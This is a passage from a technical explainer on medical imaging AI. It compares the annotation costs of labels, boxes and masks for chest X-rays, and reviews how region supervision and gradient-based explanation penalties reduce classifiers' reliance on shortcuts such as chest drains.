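Saab and colleagues round the extra costs to $280 for boxes and $12,200 for masks. The mask figure depends heavily on the number of clicks per mask, which varies with the shape of the abnormality. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that a mask takes around 100 clicks, which would raise the extra cost to $27,500. A developer could also buy fewer masks. Saab and colleagues found that 300 positive masks were enough to improve robustness, and these would cost about $370 extra.

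A mask takes more clicks than a box but fits more closely, especially around thin or curved shapes. If a tube 4 pixels wide runs diagonally across a square of 100 by 100 pixels, a mask of the tube covers about 570 pixels, while the smallest upright box around it covers 10,000, so 94% of the box is background. Coelho de Castro and colleagues found that boxes for long tubes and pacemaker wires were large for this reason. The air in a pneumothorax often forms a curved strip along the edge of the lung, so a box around it includes a good deal of normal tissue.

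### What the click count leaves out

The estimate excludes the work of finding the abnormality. This is reasonable if a radiologist has to look at the image anyway to label it, but software extracts most image-level labels from existing reports. Adding a box then means paying someone to examine the X-ray again.

If finding the lesions takes 30 seconds per image (an invented figure), each box takes 32 seconds and each mask 75 seconds. For 10,000 images, boxes would cost about $8,900 and masks about $20,800. With the search time included, boxes cost far more than the clicks alone, but masks cost only 2.3 times as much as boxes. A developer who is already paying radiologists to find the lesions therefore has a stronger case for asking them to trace the outlines too.

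Second readers raise the cost. At the same 30 seconds per reading, the 69,002 readings in Luo and colleagues' protocol would take 575 hours and cost $57,500, not counting the time to draw boxes. The protocol also covered healthy patients, whom the click count excludes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the burden on annotators and leave open whether the improvement at new hospitals justifies it.

Three-dimensional scans widen the cost gap between boxes and masks. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, and a lesion may appear in many of them. If a lesion spans 20 slices and a radiologist outlines it by hand on each, the mask takes 900 clicks instead of 45, or 15 minutes. Masks for 10,000 such lesions would cost $250,000. A three-dimensional box needs only a few more clicks than a flat one, to mark the first and last slices.

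Radiologists' time, as well as money, limits how many images can be annotated. The RSNA radiologists donated their time, and recruiting them took about six months. Shih and colleagues had hoped for more readings, but only 4,527 of the 30,000 images received three. Partly because expert time is scarce, researchers are interested in recording radiologists' eye movements during ordinary reading, which requires no drawing.

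### How far radiologists agree

Even careful experts draw different regions for the same finding. In PadChest-GR, two radiologists independently marked each finding, and 5,242 findings have two sets of boxes. The median IoU between the two sets was 0.530. In the earlier example, two equal boxes offset sideways by a third of their width had an IoU of 0.5, so the typical disagreement was nearly that large.

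These radiologists disagreed about the extent of the finding, not whether it existed. Both had the same sentence from the report, often with a location such as "right upper lobe", and both could see the patient's previous X-ray if there was one. Many of the PadChest-GR radiologists would have failed the 0.5 threshold that Luo and colleagues set for their models if they had been scored against their colleagues.

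The same shift in a box lowers IoU more when the finding is small. If two readers each draw a 10 by 10 pixel box around a nodule and one box is 2 pixels lower and 2 pixels further right, the IoU is 0.47. With 50 by 50 pixel boxes, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.85. A low IoU can therefore mean that the readers disagree about the disease, or just that the finding is small.

The RSNA readers, who had no report to guide them, also disagreed about what the images showed. Of the 4,527 images with three readings, 1,380 (30%) went to a specialist for a decision, because either the readers had no majority verdict or one of them had drawn a box that overlapped nobody else's.

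CheXlocalize measured how well radiologists agree on a finding's location and on its outline. It compared masks that three radiologists drew on the test images with reference masks from two others. Average IoU was highest for an enlarged heart, at 0.72. The three also marked the single most representative point of each finding, which fell inside the reference mask more than 90% of the time for pneumothorax and three other findings. Radiologists can thus agree on where a pneumothorax is while drawing its edges differently. The location probably matters more than the exact edge for teaching a network to look at the lung instead of a drain.

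### Findings without a clear edge

A pneumothorax has at least one sharp boundary, the pleural line, but many other findings have none. An X-ray adds up everything the beam passes through, so a hazy patch of lung can fade into normal tissue, and its outline depends on where the reader decides it ends.

Suppose a round patch is 10 units brighter than normal lung at its centre and fades evenly to nothing 50 pixels away. A radiologist who puts the edge where the patch is 5 units brighter draws a circle with a radius of 25 pixels, and one who puts it at 2 units draws a circle with a radius of 40 pixels. The two circles have an IoU of (25/40)², or 0.39, although neither radiologist has made a mistake.

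Coelho de Castro and colleagues noticed that when a finding consisted of many small spots, radiologists sometimes boxed each spot and sometimes drew one large box around the whole area. Five separate boxes of 20 by 20 pixels, compared with a 100 by 100 box that contains them, give an IoU of only 0.2. Other findings, such as thin bones or overinflated lungs, are properties of a whole structure, so it makes little sense to ask radiologists to outline them.

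Radiologists annotating PadChest-GR were instructed to draw no boxes for a diffuse finding if the boxes would cover more than half of the image. Of the 7,037 positive findings, 11.7% have no box, and osteopenia (low bone density) has one box across 13 images. Anyone who trains on this dataset has to distinguish "present but without a box" from "absent", or the training software will count disease that covers most of the image as background.

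### Turning several opinions into one target

Most training methods expect one region per finding, so developers need a rule for combining readers' annotations. Luo and colleagues had a senior radiologist resolve disagreements. VinDr-CXR includes all three readers' boxes for the training images, so users can choose how to combine them. PadChest-GR uses one reader's version, preferring an annotation that has boxes, then one that lies mostly inside the other, then one by a senior radiologist. If further rules on the number and size of boxes still left a tie, the choice was random, as happened for 436 findings. The dataset also includes the version that was not chosen.

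Where readers' boxes overlapped, the RSNA team kept only the shared area, provided it covered at least half of one box. Most training images had a single reader and needed no merging, so the training boxes were larger, averaging 77,663 pixels compared with 51,063 in the test set. A model that learned the training boxes perfectly would therefore draw boxes too large for the test. If an average test box lay entirely inside an average training box, the IoU would be 0.66, and the model would lose a third of the possible score because of how the organisers merged the readers' boxes.

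### Letting software do part of the work

Language models now handle much of the preparation for drawing boxes. For PadChest-GR in 2024, GPT-4 received each Spanish report with the finding labels that radiologists had previously assigned. It wrote one sentence per finding, translated it into English and matched it to the recorded locations. Two radiologists then checked every study, and three senior colleagues reviewed the 989 on which they disagreed. Radiologists drew the boxes only after these checks. The final collection included 3,099 of the 4,000 abnormal studies selected at the start.

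People decided where each finding was, and GPT-4 phrased it. The model sometimes cut sentences short or translated too literally, writing "condensation" for "consolidation". The team used a version from June 2023, so newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

Radiologists can also draw masks with the help of a segmentation foundation model, such as Meta's Segment Anything (2023), which is a large network trained on many outlined images. The user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask for the user to correct. If a radiologist needs two clicks for the box and five for corrections, a mask takes 7 clicks instead of 45. In Saab and colleagues' example, the extra cost over labels would fall from $12,222 to about $1,670. The saving is lost if the model's first mask is so poor that the radiologist has to start again.

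Developers can remove the radiologist from the annotation process altogether. Flanders and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers can create training labels by combining foundation models for images with labels that language models extract from reports. A report that places a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung contains an expert's judgement about location, but the image model converts those words into pixels.

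How much of a radiologist's expertise an annotation reflects depends on what she contributed. If she drew the box and a model only refined its edge, she still chose the location. But if she approved a region that a model proposed, she may have accepted a mistake she would not have made herself. Two radiologists who review the same model-generated draft may agree because of the draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the region is right.

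The SIIM-ACR team tried model-drawn proposals for pneumothorax and reported the results in 2020. The proposals seemed to speed up the work and caught a relatively high share of cases, but they also included more false alarms. A reviewer can delete a false alarm quickly but may never notice a pneumothorax that the model misses.

A worse problem arises if the region comes from a classifier trained on image-level labels. In the earlier heat-map example, half of the pneumothorax score came from a drainage tube. A region drawn from that map would include the tube, and a second network trained on it would learn that the tube is part of the disease, which is the shortcut developers had hoped the annotation would remove.

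Foundation models can draw a sharp outline around diffuse disease even where the image has no edge, and the outline may follow a rib or a tube because those borders are clearer. A single sharp mask also hides how much several human readers would have disagreed.

Hand-drawn regions matter most in the test set. A few errors among thousands of training masks may do little harm, but a model tested against another model's outlines can score well by repeating that model's mistakes.

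## Training models to locate the disease

Developers who have boxes or masks can train a network to predict them, so that it learns to locate the pneumothorax. A simple rule then turns the predicted regions into a diagnosis. Researchers call the task detection if the network predicts boxes and segmentation if it predicts masks.

### How the target changes

A segmentation network outputs a probability for every pixel. Its loss is usually the same cross-entropy that classifiers use, averaged over pixels instead of images. On the example X-ray, the pixels of trapped air have the label yes, and all the others, including the drain pixels, have the label no. If the network gives a drain pixel a probability of 0.8, the slope of the loss for that pixel is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so training lowers the pixel's score. With an image-level label, training on the same X-ray could make the network rely more on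 the drain.

In the earlier set of 1,000 X-rays, 160 of the 200 images with a drain had the label "pneumothorax". With masks, the drain's pixels are negative in all 200 images, except where the tube lies over the trapped air. The drain can still help the network a little, because the network's output for one pixel also depends on the area around it. Saab and colleagues point out that a tube's position in the chest is a clue to where the trapped air is.

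Detection takes more steps. The detector that Luo and colleagues built in 2021, called CheXDet, works as follows.

1. An image network converts the X-ray into feature maps at several scales, and further layers combine them.
2. A second network proposes boxes and scores each one as lesion or background.
3. The final layers take the best proposals, give each a probability for every disease and adjust its coordinates.

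The loss is the sum of the classification errors and the coordinate errors. A coordinate error of d (in rescaled units) adds 0.5d² to the loss if d is below 1 and d − 0.5 otherwise. An error of 0.4 therefore adds 0.08, and an error of 3 adds 2.5 instead of the 4.5 that the squared formula would give. This limits the influence of a few badly placed boxes.

### From regions back to one score

To make a diagnosis or calculate an AUROC, developers need one number per image. Luo and colleagues used the highest probability among the image's boxes. If CheXDet draws three boxes with pneumothorax probabilities of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.72, the image scores 0.72. A single false box can therefore cause a false alarm.

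*A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* (Hooper, Chen and colleagues, 2023) recommends a rule with two thresholds for scoring an image from its segmentation. A pixel counts as diseased if its probability is at least 0.5, and an image counts as positive if it has at least 100 such pixels. A positive image's score is the average probability of its diseased pixels, and a negative image's score is the average probability of its pixels below 0.5. If all other pixels are near zero, an image with 100 pixels at 0.6 scores 0.6, while one with 99 pixels at 0.95 scores close to zero. Because 100 pixels are only about 0.01% of a 1,024 by 1,024 X-ray, this jump is less drastic than it sounds.

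They tested this rule on pneumothorax in chest X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs and fractures in CT scans of the neck. It did about as well as the best of several small networks they trained to convert masks into diagnoses. On all three tasks, it also had a higher AUROC than a network that predicted the label and mask together from shared layers.

A correct image-level score can still come from the wrong region. The segmentation network found 74% of the scans with a neck fracture, but only 55% when it also had to mark the fracture in the right place. For pneumothorax, the figures were 87% and 85%.

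### Why location should weaken a shortcut

Saab and colleagues analysed artificial images of 40 by 40 pixels to explain why spatial specificity might help. Each diseased image contains an 8-by-8-pixel lesion at a random position. A 12-by-12-pixel shortcut appears in every diseased training image and in no healthy one. In the test images, the shortcut appears half the time, whether or not there is a lesion.

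Each pixel's brightness is random with a variance of 1. The mean is 0 for background, 2 for the lesion and −10 for the shortcut, so the shortcut is larger and much easier to see, like a drain beside a faint pleural line. The model assumes that the lesion and shortcut never overlap, and that a pixel outside the lesion is equally likely to belong to the shortcut whether or not the supervision marks it as positive.

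The first of their two measures is the variance of brightness across all the pixels that the supervision marks as positive. If those pixels look alike, the network should find it easier to represent the disease in a consistent way. An image-level label in effect marks the whole image, of which 4% is lesion (64 of 1,600 pixels), 9% is shortcut (144 pixels) and 87% is background. The variance is the average squared brightness minus the square of the average brightness:

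- average brightness: 0.04 × 2 + 0.09 × (−10) = −0.82
- average squared brightness: 1 + 0.04 × 2² + 0.09 × (−10)² = 10.16
- variance: 10.16 − (−0.82)² = 9.49

With an exact mask, every positive pixel belongs to the lesion, so the average brightness is 2, the average squared brightness is 1 + 2² = 5, and the variance is 5 − 4 = 1. Marking the whole image gives a higher variance, and nearly all of the increase comes from the shortcut. Without the shortcut, the variance would be only 1.15.

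The second measure is mutual information, which here is how much knowing whether a positive pixel belongs to a shortcut reduces uncertainty about whether it belongs to a lesion. The table applies the paper's formulas to four levels of spatial specificity.

| Area marked positive | Spatial specificity r | Share that is lesion | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 4% | 9.49 | 0.006 |
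| 14 by 14 pixels | 10 | 33% | 8.62 | 0.037 |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 20 | 64% | 6.05 | 0.051 |
| 8 by 8 pixels (exact mask) | 40 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The variance falls at every step, but mostly at the end. It is still 6.05 when the area includes a one-pixel border of background around the lesion. Whether it falls steadily depends on how conspicuous the shortcut is. If the shortcut's mean were −5 instead of −10, the variance would rise from 3.27 for the whole image to 3.77 for the 14 by 14 area before falling to 1. Saab and colleagues state a condition that rules out such cases, and their settings satisfy it.

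As the marked area shrinks from the whole image to an exact mask of the lesion, mutual information rises about ninefold and then drops to zero. When the supervision marks the whole image, almost every pixel is background, so learning that a pixel is part of a shortcut, and therefore not lesion, adds little information. The same fact is more informative when 64% of the marked pixels are lesion. The drop to zero occurs because an exact mask contains no shortcut pixels. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can rise at first, and they prove that it falls once the lesion fills at least 64% of the marked area. A box around a curved strip of air may well contain less disease than that. The mutual information argument is therefore a reason to prefer exact masks to labels, but it gives little reason to expect that a loose box will help.

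They also trained a segmentation network on 150 of these artificial images, with annotations at several levels of spatial specificity, and robust AUROC rose as the marked area shrank. To see why, they compared the network's internal values for images with and without the shortcut, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For healthy images, the similarity was 0.13 with whole-image labels and 0.89 with exact masks, so adding the shortcut changed the internal values much less in the mask-trained network. This comparison is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than either measure, because the measures describe only the training data.

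Hooper and colleagues offer a second argument, which applies even without a shortcut. Most pixels in a diseased image are background, so its pixels as a group look much like those of a healthy image. Lesion pixels and background pixels differ more. They measure these differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The divergence between background and lesion pixels is at least P/Q times the divergence between pixels from healthy and diseased images, where P is the share of images with disease and Q is the share of all pixels that are lesion. If the lesion covers 4% of each diseased image, the first divergence is at least 25 times the second.

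Segmentation should therefore help most with small lesions, but the results only partly support this. With all the training data, segmentation improved AUROC most for neck fractures (by 6.1%), where the target filled 0.6% of the scan, and least for melanoma (by 0.6%), where it filled 26%. With a tenth of the data, however, AUROC improved by 10.0% for pneumothorax, 6.9% for melanoma and only 2.8% for fractures. The theory also applies to one pixel at a time, while a classifier can combine evidence from the whole image.

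### Labels, boxes and masks compared

For their main experiment, Saab and colleagues divided the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax collection into 10,096 training, 951 validation and 1,000 test images.

The second task was to tell melanomas from harmless moles in a collection of 2,594 images. The training images had exaggerated links between the diagnosis and seven artefacts, including rulers, ink, hair and dark corners. The test images reversed those links, so every score on this test is a robust AUROC.

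The table gives averages over three training runs. JTT and GEORGE are methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts without information about location.

| Supervision | Pneumothorax, all test images | Pneumothorax, robust | Melanoma, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, standard training | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Labels, JTT | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Labels, GEORGE | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Boxes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
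| Masks | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The five methods performed almost equally well on the whole pneumothorax test set. But on patients for whom the drain is misleading, the network trained on labels in the standard way did no better than guessing, while the one trained on masks ranked 82% of pairs correctly.

"Just train twice" (JTT, 2021) trains a first model, then gives the training images it got wrong more weight when training a second. In the set of 1,000 X-rays, a first model that detects only drains misclassifies 40 untreated pneumothoraces and 40 patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. If each of these 80 images counts 8.7 times, about 31% of patients in the weighted set have a pneumothorax whether or not they have a drain, so the drain no longer helps predict one. In practice, the first model will also misclassify some faint or mislabelled images, which then get extra weight too.

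GEORGE (2020) also starts with a first model, but it sorts the training images into clusters by that model's internal values, ideally separating treated from untreated patients. It then trains a second model to do as well as possible on whichever cluster has the highest loss. On pneumothorax, GEORGE achieved about two thirds of the improvement from boxes and half of the improvement from masks, at no annotation cost. It is therefore a reasonable but weaker alternative for developers who cannot afford any drawing.

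Boxes did not help with melanoma. Models trained with boxes did worse on average than those trained with labels, but results varied too much between runs to show that boxes did harm. Saab and colleagues found that the boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than the masks did, so they included more of the artefacts. Some artefacts, such as hair, lie over the lesion itself, so even a mask cannot exclude them.

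The variance measure fits this pattern. On the X-rays, it was 0.99 for labels, 0.47 for boxes and 0.42 for masks, so boxes achieved most of the reduction that masks did. On the skin images, it was 1.28, 1.14 and 0.88 respectively, so boxes achieved about a third of the reduction that masks did.

However, the experiment changed more than the annotations. The label-trained network was a plain ResNet-50, while the networks trained on boxes and masks used a U-Net, a design made for segmentation, with a more elaborate image encoder. They also trained on images with random changes in shape, position, brightness and contrast, which Saab and colleagues do not mention for the label-trained network. These differences could explain part of the rise from 0.46 to 0.72 or 0.82. The comparison of boxes with masks is cleaner, because the "boxes" were masks filled out to rectangles and both networks had the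 same design and training procedure.

Hooper and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, addressed much of this problem in 2023. They matched the training procedures, including the random changes to the images, and used another collection, CANDID, with 19,237 chest X-rays. Robust AUROC was 0.58 with labels and 0.84 with masks, close to the earlier results. When both kinds of network had the same ResNet-50 backbone, ordinary AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.80 with labels and 0.91 with masks. A larger label-trained network, ResNet-101, reached only 0.82. These checks did not measure robust AUROC, but they make it unlikely that network design explains most of the effect.

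Training on masks also made the network's detection rate depend less on where the pneumothorax was. The label-trained network found 92% of pneumothoraces in the lower right of the chest but only 71% of those in the upper left, where the one in the example X-ray is. The mask-trained network found 94% in its best region and 87% in its worst.

### How few masks are enough

Drawing masks for a whole collection takes a lot of work, so Saab and colleagues also trained models on smaller sets. The table shows the robust AUROC for pneumothorax.

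| Training images | Boxes | Masks | Masks with pixel similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1,100 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2,200 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10,096 | 0.72 | 0.82 | not tested |

With 600 images, 300 of which showed a pneumothorax, masks gave a score 0.20 higher than labels did with the full training set, and roughly matched GEORGE's score with all the labels. Boxes did just as well at this size and need far fewer clicks, so they are the better choice for a small project. The score with boxes stopped improving at about 2,200 images, while the score with masks kept rising, so the extra precision of masks seems to help only when there are many of them.

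The last column shows the results of adding a loss term, based on the variance argument, that pushes the network's internal values for all diseased pixels closer together. This improved results by 0.04 with 600 images but did not help with 2,200. A semi-supervised method, which also learns from images without annotations, gained 0.02 with 600 images and nothing with 2,200.

Hooper and colleagues found that masks also reduce the number of images needed for ordinary accuracy. On CANDID, training on 198 images, a twentieth of the full set, gave an AUROC of 0.86 with masks and 0.74 with labels. The result with masks was still below the 0.90 that the classifier reached with labels for all 3,978 images. With a tenth of the training data, they report, segmentation beat classification trained on all of it.

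Combining masks with labels closed that gap. A network trained on the 198 masks first drew provisional masks on 3,780 other images that had only image-level labels. The researchers erased anything it drew on images labeled negative, and discarded images labeled positive if it drew nothing on them. A second network trained on the result had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 when trained on 3,978 hand-drawn masks. Hospitals can extract labels from their reports almost for free, so this may be the most practical way to use a small number of masks.

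### Boxes at new hospitals

Robust AUROC measures reliance on one known shortcut. Luo and colleagues instead tested whether boxes help at new hospitals, where unknown shortcuts may fail too. They compared CheXDet with CheXNet, the label-trained DenseNet-121 whose AUROC for fractures had dropped sharply on outside datasets. Both models learned from the same 28,673 X-rays.

On new patients from the same source, the two models showed no statistically significant difference for any of the nine diseases when each was trained on at least 40% of the training data. The next table gives their AUROC on 24,536 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The second column shows CheXNet trained with an additional 179,919 label-only images from CheXpert, and the third shows CheXDet trained with only a fifth of its boxes.

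| Disease | CheXNet | CheXNet with added labels | CheXDet, 20% of boxes | CheXDet, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Aortic calcification | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
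| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With all the boxes, CheXDet was reliably better for the first four diseases and no different for the other five. Fractures, nodules and masses can appear almost anywhere and take up little of the image, and for these three, training on a fifth of the boxes worked better than training on all of the labels. The heart is always in the same place, so a box around it adds little to what the network can learn from labels. On a second outside dataset, which covered fewer diseases, CheXDet did better for fractures (0.67 against 0.51), nodules or masses (0.80 against 0.68) and pneumothorax (0.87 against 0.84).

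The extra labels did not consistently improve performance. On PadChest they improved it for three diseases and reduced it for three others, and at the original hospital they lowered the AUROC for four. However, the larger training set was also noisier and less like the original one, because software had extracted the CheXpert labels from reports and the CheXpert patients were on average 12 years older. The result therefore does not show that large numbers of labels are useless.

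CheXDet and CheXNet also differ in ways unrelated to annotation. CheXDet uses a different image network, combines features at several scales and receives images of 768 by 768 pixels, while CheXNet receives 512 by 512. A nodule that is 8 pixels wide in CheXNet's input is therefore 12 pixels wide in CheXDet's. Small findings would benefit most from the higher resolution, and they are the ones that improved.

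If resolution explained the whole improvement, however, CheXDet should also have done better at the original hospital. It did not, although CheXNet may have compensated there by using shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across four X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of dataset, which is some evidence against design as the explanation. Boxes probably contributed to the improvement, but the experiment cannot show how much. Other methods avoid this problem by keeping the same classifier and penalising it for relying on pixels outside the box, but their results at new hospitals conflict.

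The pneumothorax results are weak evidence about whether a model relies on drains, because one that does can still do well at new hospitals. CheXDet's scores also fell at new hospitals, from 0.96 to 0.78 and 0.67 for fractures. Luo and colleagues believe it too had learned shortcuts, though to a lesser degree.

### Tests with newer networks

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned from a broad collection of images, and adapt it to their task. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight of them on SIIM-ACR. They first left each model's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using image-level labels. AUROC for pneumothorax ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, but the counts of drains in their data imply that a model that detected only drains would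 have scored 0.81.

Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, most models found nearly all of those with a drain present, and the best found 97%. Without a drain, all eight models were no better than guessing. Further training of the whole network raised the best result for patients without a drain to 72%.

The same models did not benefit from drains when outlining a small pneumothorax, but their outlines were poor. Li and colleagues scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The best network, which was also the only one not pretrained on other images, scored 0.31 without a drain and 0.25 with one, equivalent to an IoU of 0.18 and 0.14. The lack of benefit from drains is consistent with the idea that segmentation relies less on them. However, every image in the segmentation test showed a pneumothorax, so the networks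 never had to leave a healthy lung unmarked, as they would to make a diagnosis.

Kina and Petersen (2026) pose a stronger challenge to region annotation in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They kept image-level labels and corrected the model's scores after training. They also used SIIM-ACR, with the drain labels from Saab's team. A DenseNet-121 with standard training had an AUROC of 0.99 on test images where relying on the drain gave the right answer and 0.50 where it gave the wrong one. After the correction, the figures were 0.89 and 0.73.

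The correction adjusts the scores of patients with and without a drain separately, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. In the set of 1,000 X-rays, 80% of patients with a drain had a pneumothorax, compared with 5% of patients without a drain. Suppose the network gives a typical patient with a drain a score of 0.8, and an untreated patient with a faint pleural line a score of 0.2. The second score is far above what one would expect for a patient without a drain, so adjusting both groups to a rate of 50% raises it to 0.83 and lowers the first to 0.5, which ranks the untreated patient higher.

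This suggests that networks trained on labels learn more about the disease than their robust AUROC indicates, but that the drain outweighs it in the final score. Kina and Petersen report that their method beats the boxes used by Saab's team. However, the scores of 0.73 and 0.72 come from different test images, and the first is based on only 50, so the two are better described as about equal. Masks reached 0.82. Unlike boxes and masks, the correction also requires someone to know about the shortcut in advance and to record whether it is present for every new patient.

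Kina and Petersen also tested two foundation models on CheXpert images. Without the correction, AUROC was about 0.90 where the drain was a helpful cue and between 0.57 and 0.64 where it was a misleading one, so newer networks still have this problem. Neither this study nor the one by Li and colleagues compared the robust AUROC of the same modern network trained in turn on labels, boxes and masks, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

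Two other recent projects improved label-trained models without anyone drawing regions on the images. *RoentMod*, the X-ray editing tool from 2025, can also produce training data. Its developers put real X-rays and their edited versions in the same training batch, which reduced shortcut use and improved results on images from PadChest and CheXpert.

*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a large system from Thailand trained only on image-level labels. On 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals, its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.992. Its heat maps located 78% of lesions at an IoU threshold of 0.5, far better than the label-trained networks of 2017 and 2021. Pneumothorax was the hardest finding to locate, at 64%. With enough data, a network can evidently learn a good deal about location from labels alone, but a high overall AUROC does not rule out that it uses chest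 drains to detect pneumothorax.

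## Penalising models for using evidence outside the marked region

Segmentation and detection networks output regions, and a further rule turns the regions into a diagnosis. Developers can also keep an ordinary classifier, which outputs one probability per disease, and use the radiologist's region only to calculate the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × explanation penalty

The explanation penalty grows when the prediction depends on pixels outside the marked region, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. After training, the classifier needs only the X-ray, with no marked region, and its size and speed are unchanged. Developers can annotate just part of a training collection, because the software can leave out the penalty for images with no marked region. The methods differ mainly in how they measure what a prediction depends on.

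### Penalising the slope at each pixel

The training software can calculate how the output changes with the brightness of each pixel, as well as the slope of the loss for each weight. On the example X-ray, a steep slope at the drain's pixels means that making the drain slightly brighter or darker would change the prediction.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised these slopes in areas that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. With two classes, the penalty for one image is:

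Σ [Aᵢ × ∂(ln p + ln(1 − p)) / ∂xᵢ]²

Here p is the predicted probability of disease and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Aᵢ is 1 if the pixel is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so with a mask of the disease, Aᵢ is 1 for every pixel outside the mask. In most experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ to 1,000, which made the penalty about as large as the cross-entropy. They decided against rewarding steep slopes inside the relevant area because those slopes should often be small too, when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how steep they should be.

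One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, while in the test images it was random. A network with standard training got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. A network trained and tested on digits without squares got 96% of its test images right. Adding the penalty solved this problem. In a simpler test, two rules both gave the right answer, and networks always learned the same one. Annotating 50 images, about 0.2% of the dataset, was enough to make them learn the other, provided that every batch included annotated images.

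With two classes, this penalty has an odd property. Let z be the raw score that the network converts into p. As z rises, ln p changes at a rate of 1 − p and ln(1 − p) changes at a rate of −p, so their sum changes at a rate of 1 − 2p. The slope at each pixel is therefore:

∂(ln p + ln(1 − p)) / ∂xᵢ = (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

When p is 0.5, the first factor is zero, so the image has no penalty however strongly its score depends on the drain. The squared factor is 16 times as large when p is 0.9 (0.64) as when p is 0.6 (0.04). A network can therefore lower its penalty by making less confident predictions instead of relying less on the drain, although the cross-entropy discourages this. The penalty is also weakest on uncertain cases, such as faint pneumothoraces, where a drain could easily change the diagnosis.

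Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, used a penalty that does not fade in this way. Their network has one output for disease, z₁, and one for health, z₀. The difference between them is the raw score z. The penalty is:

√ Σ [(1 − Mᵢ) × ∂|z₁ − z₀| / ∂xᵢ]²

Mᵢ is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside it. The slope of |z₁ − z₀| is as steep as that of z, even when p is very close to 0.5. Simpson and colleagues also describe a version that penalises the disease output alone. They tested the difference between the two outputs because a pixel that raises both equally does not help the network tell the classes apart.

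The 2019 experiments used only 64 or 128 training images per task and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the penalty, AUROC rose by 0.027 for the liver, 0.013 for the heart and 0.007 for pancreatic tumours, but fell by 0.028 for brain tumours, from 0.826 to 0.798. These results give little reason to expect that the penalty will improve ordinary accuracy.

### A worked example with a lesion and a marker

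The effect on a shortcut is easier to see in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model scores each patient as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the strength of the lesion in the image and x₂ is the strength of a marker somewhere else. In the training set, every patient with the disease has a lesion of strength 1 and a marker of strength k = 3, and healthy patients have neither. The model has to give the diseased patients some score c, so:

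w₁ + k·w₂ = c

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Suppose that training chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squares, since common training methods favour small weights. The slope of the score at the marker is w₂, so the explanation penalty adds λw₂², and training minimises:

w₁² + (1 + λ)w₂²

At the minimum, an extra unit of score must cost the same through either weight. Through the lesion it costs 2w₁, and through the marker it costs 2(1 + λ)w₂/k. Setting these equal gives w₂ = k·w₁/(1 + λ), and substituting this into the first equation gives the marker's share of the score:

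k·w₂/c = k²/(1 + λ + k²)

The table shows the result for c = 1. The last two columns are for a new hospital where the marker is reversed, so that only healthy patients have it.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Marker's share of the score | New hospital: score with disease | New hospital: score without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
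| 80 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All three models fit the training set perfectly. With a cut-off of 0.5 for disease, the model with no penalty misclassifies every patient at the new hospital, and the model with λ = 80 classifies every patient correctly. The model with λ = 8 cannot separate the two groups.

In general, the penalty helps here only if λ is greater than k² − 1, so a marker of strength 10 needs a λ above 99. Developers seldom know how conspicuous a shortcut is compared with the disease, so they have to find λ by trial and error. An ordinary test set will not help them choose, because every value of λ gives the same perfect score when the marker still accompanies the disease.

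The example also makes the penalty look better than it may be in practice. Every lesion is clearly visible, so the model loses no accuracy by relying on the lesion instead of the marker. If some pneumothoraces were too faint to see, ignoring the drain would lower the score on an ordinary test. The marker also lies entirely outside the mask, but a drain may cross the trapped air, and the penalty doesn't apply to the part of the drain inside the mask.

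### Comparing an X-ray with a scrambled copy

A slope penalty can miss a network's dependence on a drain. If the network's score jumps when a faint drain appears and then levels off as the drain becomes clearer, small changes to a clearly visible drain will hardly affect the score, so the penalty will be small.

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) avoided slopes with a method they call ActDiff, short for activation difference.

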